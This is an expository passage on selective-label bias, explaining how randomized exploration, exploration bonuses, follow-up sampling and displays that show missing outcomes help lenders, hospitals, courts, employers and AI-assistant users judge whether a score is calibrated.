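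Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, propose a compromise in which the lender accepts everyone above the threshold, nobody below a lower limit, and a random share of those in between, updating both cutoffs as outcomes arrive. They prove that a lender that never explores will overestimate the typical scores of both good and bad applicants, and that sampling at every score below the threshold corrects this in the long run. Sampling only down to the limit also corrects it, but the proof assumes that each group's scores have a single peak and that the lender knows the shape of the distribution except for one number. The lender then infers the distribution below the limit from the distribution above it, and has no outcomes from below the limit to check that inference.

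In their simulations, sampling deeper corrected the estimates faster and led to fewer wrong decisions overall. But it did worse when mistakes counted more heavily the further the cases were from the threshold. In a test on census data, the estimate for high earners in the non-white group was still off at the end because the data contained only 1,080 of them. A sampling plan therefore needs enough cases from each group whose scores matter.

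Yang and colleagues also consider a small loan as a cheaper test, which is less reliable because some people repay a small loan but would default on a large one. Suppose half of those who would default on an ordinary loan repay a small one. In the 0.10 band, 55% would repay either, and half of the other 45% would repay the small loan, so the lender sees 77.5%. If it knows the half, it can work backwards:

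(0.775 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.55.

The correction doubles the width of the interval, so the lender needs four times as many small loans to get the same precision. If the lender uses the 77.5% without the correction, it will badly overrate the band.

The lender will have to repeat the trial, whichever cases it samples. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a population that changes in response to the decision maker's published model. If applicants change in this way, the results of last year's lottery may not hold for this year's applicants.

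### Apple tasting and the bank loan problem

Computer scientists have studied the same problem since the early 1990s under the name "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes a learner in a packing plant who decides from each apple's appearance whether to taste it, and finds out whether it is good or rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) measures success by regret, the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best fixed rule in a set of rules. The set is learnable if regret grows more slowly than the number of apples, so the extra mistakes per apple shrink towards zero.

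A classic solution is to act on a random few of the cases that look not worth acting on, so that their outcomes are seen. Randomness isn't strictly necessary. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any set of rules that can be learned in the easiest setting with full feedback can also be learned without random choices when outcomes are seen only for the cases acted on. These guarantees cover how many mistakes the learner makes over a long run, not how well calibrated a score is today.

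Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, describe a machine version of the hot stove effect, in which a lender's model keeps rejecting good applicants because it never sees them repay. Their remedy is to make the model optimistic where it lacks data:

1. Add the new applicants to the training data as if they had all repaid.
2. Retrain the model on everything.
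3. Lend to those whom the retrained model predicts will repay.

A few invented repayments hardly change the prediction when the lender has thousands of outcomes for similar people, but when it has almost none, they can change the prediction enough for the applicant to get a loan. The real outcome then replaces the invented one.

An exploration bonus serves the same purpose more openly by adding points to the scores of unfamiliar cases. For example, suppose a firm has interviewed 400 applicants with one background and hired 30% of them, and 10 with another background and hired 20%. The 95% intervals for these rates have upper ends of 34% and 45%, respectively. If the firm ranks applicants by the upper end, it will interview more people from the second group, despite that group's lower hiring rate so far. If the second group's rate is still 20% after 100 interviews, its upper end drops to 28%,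 and the firm favors the first group again.

### An exploration bonus in hiring

Li and colleagues applied this idea to the Fortune 500 firm described earlier, which received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. The firm rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé stage, and about 90% of its interviews didn't lead to a hire.

They trained two algorithms on the 48,719 applications from 2016 and 2017, using the outcomes of the 2,617 people who had interviews. The conventional algorithm ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring one ranked them by

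predicted chance + 1.96 × bonus,

where the bonus was larger for applicants whose education, work history and other characteristics were unusual in the data collected so far. Both then chose among the 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019, and learned from new outcomes after every 100 applicants. Each picked as many people as the recruiters had.

| | Recruiters | Conventional algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
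|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic, of those chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women, of those chosen | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired, of those chosen (estimated for the algorithms) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm chose far more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, and its choices had a much higher estimated hiring rate. With race, ethnicity and gender removed from the data, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the hiring rate fell only slightly, so the algorithm wasn't simply selecting by race. A conventional algorithm with a demographic quota had a much lower estimated hiring rate, about 10%.

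Most of the applicants the algorithms chose had never had an interview, so Li and colleagues estimated the hiring rates in three ways:

- **They looked only at people who had interviews.** When the conventional algorithm and a model of the recruiters' preferences disagreed about whom to choose, 17–20% of the algorithm's favourites had been hired, compared with 5–8% of the recruiters'.
- **They reweighted the interviewed applicants**, which gave the figures in the table. Every applicant the algorithms chose had some estimated chance of an interview.
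- **They used the random assignment of recruiters** to study applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. Those with high algorithm scores were more likely to be hired.

The algorithms beat the recruiters under all three methods, which rest on different assumptions, so that finding is fairly solid. The evidence that exploration itself helped is weaker, because nobody got an interview as a result of the study. If the exploring algorithm picked 50 theatre majors and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could learn only from those five. Neither algorithm showed clear signs of learning over the 16 months. The exploring algorithm's lower hiring rate may result from trying unfamiliar applicants, though the two algorithms' rates were about equal by the end.

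Li and colleagues simulated a longer period in which one group's applicants steadily improved until the firm would have hired all of them. When that group was Black applicants, the exploring algorithm detected the improvement much sooner than the conventional algorithm because it was already selecting some of them. The conventional algorithm eventually caught up. All of these results measure applicants' quality by whether the firm hires them, not by how well they do the job.

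An exploration bonus is also a poor substitute for random selection when the aim is to check a score. The algorithm chooses by a fixed rule, so some applicants have no chance of selection, and weighting the chosen applicants cannot make them represent those with no chance. A firm that uses a bonus to find better applicants could fill a few interview slots at random and use those interviews to measure calibration.

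### When chance shouldn't decide

A lender that makes a bad loan mostly risks its own money, but a court that releases a dangerous defendant by lottery risks the safety of people who never agreed to take part. Jailing people at random would be worse, and the court would learn nothing from it, because it can't see what a detained defendant would have done if released. Where a court already assigns cases to judges at random, it can get some of the same evidence without a new lottery by comparing lenient and strict judges, though not for defendants whom no judge would release.

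In medicine, the risk falls on the patient, who can consent to some risks but shouldn't have to take a serious one so that a hospital can measure its AI's calibration. Assigning treatments at random is defensible when doctors don't know which option is better, as in an ordinary clinical trial, but not when they have good reason to think that one option would hurt the patient.

| Setting | Random action | What can replace it or make it safer |
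|---|---|---|
| Loans | Usually acceptable for small sums and willing borrowers | Smaller loans, and a limit on how far below the threshold to go |
| Job interviews | Acceptable for a few places | Work samples scored by people who can't see the AI's score |
| Biopsy | Rarely acceptable for low-risk patients | A scan or blood test, or planned follow-up |
| Life support | Never acceptable to withdraw it at random | A longer waiting period for everyone before a decision |
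| Pretrial release | Not acceptable for defendants thought dangerous | Comparison of lenient and strict judges |

### Finding outcomes without acting

Sometimes the outcome happens whether or not anyone acts, and only needs recording. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) does this for a program that trades crypto tokens. A token's price keeps moving after the program declines to buy it, so the later price can be looked up. Rejected loan applicants, job candidates and bail applicants have no such record unless somebody sets one up. Even for tokens, the later price doesn't show exactly what the program would have earned, because buying the token might have moved the price.

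Disease in untested patients is a middle case. A hospital that waits for people to come back with symptoms will miss those who moved away or whose disease develops slowly. It can get better evidence by tracing every patient in a random sample of those with low scores, using the same weights as in the loan trial. It also needs to set a fixed follow-up period, because a patient who is well after three months may be ill after three years.

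Expert review is cheaper, but it provides an opinion rather than an outcome. It is more useful if the reviewers can't see the AI's score, and if some of the cases they review have known outcomes, as in the cardiac arrest study, so that the organiser can measure the reviewers' errors.

Scoring the rejected cases again does not supply their outcomes. *AI-BAAM* (2025) built a credit model for small Malaysian businesses from approved applicants, then applied it to 264 rejected ones. The model rated 256 as high risk and none as low risk, which the paper takes as a sign that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But nobody saw whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The result shows that the model's ratings match the decisions of the people who rejected these applicants, and the model was trained on applicants those same people had approved.

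### Checking an AI assistant's answers at random

Someone who uses an AI assistant can run the same kind of trial with hardly any of these risks, because checking a fact takes only time. Suppose a researcher asks for 200 facts in a month, uses 150 without checking and discards the 50 that look wrong. She then looks up 15 of the used answers and 10 of the discarded ones, all chosen at random.

| Answers | Number | Checked | Right | Weight | Estimated right |
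|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used unchecked | 150 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 140 |
| Discarded | 50 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 25 | 18 | | 160 (80%) |

If she had judged the assistant only by the answers she used, she would have put its accuracy at 93%, or at 70% if she had also counted every discarded answer as wrong. She also learns that she may be discarding about 20 correct answers a month. These figures are rough, since one error in 15 checks is compatible with an error rate of up to about 30%, and even 30 checks with no errors are compatible with a rate of up to about 10%. As long as the assistant hasn't changed, she can combine the results from several months and group them by stated confidence to see whether "90% sure" answers are right about 90% of the time.

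Checking only the answers that look doubtful isn't enough. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) used AI readers to classify administrative texts and add up the money involved. When the system accepted some of the AI's labels without review, the total could still be misleading even if people checked the remaining texts carefully, because it included errors from the accepted labels. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) deals with a similar gap in training a program to predict when a rule of thumb is wrong. The program receives the correct answer only when it predicts that the rule is wrong, so the method also checks a random share of the cases where it predicts that the rule is right.

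She should also fix the rate of checking in advance. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, models a person's estimate of an assistant's reliability as

(κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n),

where ρ₀ is the reliability the person was told to expect, κ is how many answers that statement is worth to them, and m is how many of the n answers so far turned out right. Someone who was told 90%, and gives that the weight of 10 answers, will believe 98% after seeing 40 correct answers in a row. In the model, people check less as this number rises. Trattner offers simulations rather than new experiments, but cites earlier findings that people monitor automated aids less once the aids have proved reliable. A rule such as "look up every answer whose number ends in 7" keeps the checks going after the assistant has earned her trust, which is when she would otherwise stop finding its mistakes.

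## Showing users a record that includes what is missing

After a lottery, a lender may have good estimates for the applicants it rejects, but its managers may still judge the score by the share of loans repaid. To correct their impression of the score, the lender has to change what they see. Researchers have tested a few ways of helping people allow for missing outcomes, mostly in abstract tasks without AI scores.

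### Leaving visible gaps

The simplest such record lists every case and leaves the outcome blank where nobody saw it. Esponda and Vespa gave people a record like this in *Endogenous sample selection* (2018). In each of 100 rounds, a participant and two computers voted on whether a company should invest in a risky or a safe project, and the majority decided. If the company invested in the safe project, the participant did not find out whether the risky one was good.

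One in four risky projects was good. For 66 participants, the computers had private information and voted for the risky project every time it was good and a third of the time when it was bad. The company therefore invested in good projects more often, much as the first lender's officers approved better applicants. For the other 68 participants, the computers voted at random.

After every round, participants saw the full history of votes and results, with a dash wherever the outcome was unknown. At the end, they estimated the share of risky projects that were good. The table covers the four in five participants whose choices had settled by then.

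| Computers | Good, of all risky projects | Good, of those with a visible outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted at random | 25% | 25% | 31% |
| Had private information | 26% | 56% | 48% |

Participants in the second row mostly believed what they saw, even though their history contained a strong clue. Whenever the computers disagreed and the participant's vote led to the investment, the project was bad. But when Esponda and Vespa asked how often the risky project was good in rounds where the participant's vote was decisive, the average answer was 45%, while the correct answer was zero. Only three participants correctly explained what they should have done.

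Everyone saw the dashes, so the experiment can't show whether they helped a little. It does show that they weren't enough.

### Drawing attention to the gaps

A reminder seems to work better. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had a computer draw six numbers, each from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and asked participants to estimate their average. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the other numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it before starting.

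In one task, participants saw 150, then 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Anyone who had guessed "above" could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100, where the possible numbers average 70, so the best estimate was (520 + 2 × 70) / 6 = 110. The median answer was 120.

Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the missing numbers and 1 means ignoring them. He then classed each of the 224 participants in three versions of the task by the level that fitted more of their answers than any other. That level was at or very close to 1 for 51 people (23%) and close to 0 for about a third. The classes are rough because people weren't consistent. Among those classed as ignoring the missing numbers completely, an average of only 3.4 answers, usually out of eight, fitted that level.

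In a later comparison, Enke hinted to some participants that they should also pay attention to the numbers they weren't shown. Median neglect was 0.50 without the hint and 0.10 with it, and mean neglect was 0.50 without it and 0.30 with it. Most people apparently could do the calculation once they thought of it. In a separate question, nearly 80% correctly gave the average to expect from numbers above or below 100.

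Some other measures didn't help. Participants who learned the true average after each round neglected the missing numbers as much as those who didn't. In an earlier draft of the paper, Enke (2017) reports that people rarely changed their answers after seeing that two other participants had answered differently. Harder arithmetic increased neglect. It was about 0.25 to 0.29 higher when the numbers above 100 were awkward ones such as 104 and 148 than when they were all 130, although every missing number was a 70 in both versions. A crowded display might distract a lender's managers in the same way.

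A hint can help less in lending. Enke's participants knew how the computer chose what to show, so they could calculate what was missing. A manager who thinks about the rejected applicants still doesn't know how many would have repaid, so a hint can at most make the manager less certain.

### Writing down an estimate for each missing outcome

Shops have a related problem when a product sells out, because their records show how many units they sold but not how many more they could have sold. *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments* reports four studies in which people relied too heavily on such records. The bias grew as more of the data were cut off.

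In *A Behavioral Remedy for the Censorship Bias*, Tong, Feiler and Larrick (2018) had participants write down their own estimate of demand for every period, which could be higher than sales if the product had sold out. This significantly reduced the tendency to underestimate demand in three laboratory experiments with business and undergraduate students.

It's less clear that the remedy would work for loans. A shop that sold all 50 of its umbrellas knows that demand was at least 50, so almost any thoughtful estimate improves on the sales figure. A rejected application provides no similar limit on what the outcome could have been. A manager who assumes that rejected applicants would have defaulted would record a default for all 400, and might then become even more confident in that assumption.

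### What feedback does when people work with an AI

Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to correct a badly calibrated score if they see every outcome. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies to see whether feedback also improves the combined performance of people and AI. The studies came from an earlier review, which had found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Only 10 of the studies had told participants the right answers during the main task.

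The table gives the combined performance minus that of the better partner alone, in standard deviations. A negative number means the combination did worse.

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback | Estimated difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Those in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

(Berger and colleagues estimated each difference separately, so it doesn't exactly equal the gap between the columns.)

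The evidence that feedback helps overall is weak. The results are only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it doesn't. The ratio is 21 for studies with AI explanations, but only five publications combined explanations with feedback. Studies without explanations showed no sign that feedback helped. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks.

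These studies also compared feedback with no feedback, whereas a lender needs to know how partial feedback compares with complete feedback. In 94 of the 98 conditions with feedback, participants got it after every trial. A lender that sends its staff regular updates on repaid loans gives them feedback only on approved applicants, which could strengthen a false belief about the rejected ones.

### A report card for the lender

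Together, these experiments suggest that a display should state plainly how many outcomes are missing and do the arithmetic for the reader. The card below does this for the lender that approves on the score alone. The card is a proposal based on the experiments, none of which tested a card like it.

| Stated confidence | Applicants | Approved | Outcomes seen | Repaid, of those seen | Possible repayment in the whole band | Estimate after a lottery |
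|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 400 | 400 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 70% | 200 | 200 | 200 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 200 | 0 | 0 | Unknown | 0–100% | 65% (44–86%) |
| 10% | 200 | 0 | 0 | Unknown | 0–100% | 55% (33–77%) |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 83% | 50–90% | 74% (68–80%) |

The first six columns describe the ordinary record. The last column adds the results of lending to 20 randomly chosen applicants from each rejected band, with 95% intervals in brackets.

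A manager who sees only "83% of loans repaid" could draw several false conclusions, and each column helps to prevent one of them:

| Column | False conclusion it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The score must be good, because most loans were repaid. (With the worthless score, the 90% and 70% rows would both show 74% repaid.) |
| Applicants | The record covers everyone who applied. |
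| Approved | Experience has tested the low scores as well as the high ones. |
| Outcomes seen | Loans that are still running have already succeeded. |
| Repaid, of those seen | Every borrower had an 83% chance of repaying. |
| Possible repayment in the whole band | The rejections were right, or the low scores are as accurate as the high ones. |
| Estimate after a lottery | Nobody can find out anything about the rejected applicants. |

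"Approved" and "Outcomes seen" are identical here because every loan has ended. If 100 of the 400 loans in the top band were still running, "Outcomes seen" for that band would be 300.

A lender with loan officers also needs the range for the bands in which it makes loans. At the first lender, officers approved 150 applicants who scored 0.90, and 135 of them repaid, which matches the score. But the officers declined another 50 with that score, so the repayment rate for the whole band could be from 67.5% to 92.5%. At 0.70, the visible rate is 70% and the range is 35% to 85%. A manager who saw those ranges would have less reason to think the lender could safely drop its interviews. The card should also show who made the decisions, because the visible rate is safe to apply to a whole band only if the decisions depended on the score alone.

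### How a display can mislead

Every way of showing a missing outcome has its own risk.

Readers may ignore a blank cell, just as Esponda and Vespa's participants largely ignored the dashes. The entry "200 declined, repayment unknown" is harder to skip, and readers can't mistake it for a cell with no cases.

Filling the cell with an estimate avoids that problem, but readers may mistake the estimate for a fact. In Enke's experiment, a comparison group saw 70 or 130 in place of each missing number, depending on whether the number was below or above 100. Nothing on the screen distinguished these substitutes from real draws. The group's answers were close to correct because the substitutes were right on average. The score's own predictions would be a much worse substitute, since they would hide the score's errors in the rejected bands. An estimate should therefore go in a separate column, with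 its source and range.

Ranges can mislead too, because someone who sees "0–100%" may settle on 50%, as if the lender had evidence for the midpoint. The card could say "no evidence" beside any range that wide.

A hit rate alone doesn't show how selective the lender was. A lender that approved 600 of 1,000 applicants and had 500 loans repaid would report 83%, and so would one that approved only 60 and had 50 repaid. If there is room for only one line, "500 of 600 loans repaid, 400 applicants declined with outcomes unknown" is much better than the percentage. The researcher who spot-checked her AI assistant could write "used 150 answers, checked 15, 14 right; discarded 50, checked 10, 4 right."

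### Testing whether a display works

Asking users whether they find a card clear won't show whether it has changed what they believe. A better test is to have them predict outcomes for rejected cases:

1. Split the users at random. Show one group "83% of loans repaid" and the other the card without its lottery column.
2. Ask everyone how many of 100 rejected applicants scored 0.40 would have repaid, and for the lowest and highest numbers they would find plausible. Ask the same about applicants scored 0.10.
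3. Ask about approved applicants scored 0.70 and 0.90 as well.
4. Compare the answers with the lottery results, which neither group has seen.

The answers can show how people are treating the missing outcomes. As described earlier, an answer near 83 suggests that the person is ignoring the rejected applicants, and an answer near zero suggests that they assume those applicants would have defaulted. Answers of 40 and 10 suggest that they take the scores at face value. The lottery results should be near 65 and 55, but users can't work those out from the card without its last column. A user who understands this will give a very uncertain answer, such as "perhaps 50, but it could be almost anything", rather than a narrow range such as "40, give or take 5".

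The questions about approved applicants check whether the card just makes people distrust everything. If it doesn't, users who have seen it should still answer about 70 and 90.

A lender without a lottery can test users by hiding outcomes it already has. It could pretend that its threshold was 0.80, show users a card that counts the 200 loans scored 0.70 as rejections, and ask how many of them were repaid. This costs nothing, but it's easier than judging applicants who were actually rejected, because the score is accurate at 0.70. Users who take the score at face value would pass this test but be badly wrong about the applicants scored 0.40.

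If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the test needs about 63 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the displays. A small lender could recruit people from outside, though they may read the card differently from its own staff.

Profits are a poor substitute for these questions. Esponda and Vespa calculated that a participant who ignored selection completely would still have earned about 94% of the best possible payoff, so a display could greatly improve people's beliefs with little visible effect on earnings. The lender should also repeat the questions after a few months. Enke's hint was on the screen while participants answered, but users may stop noticing a warning they see every day.
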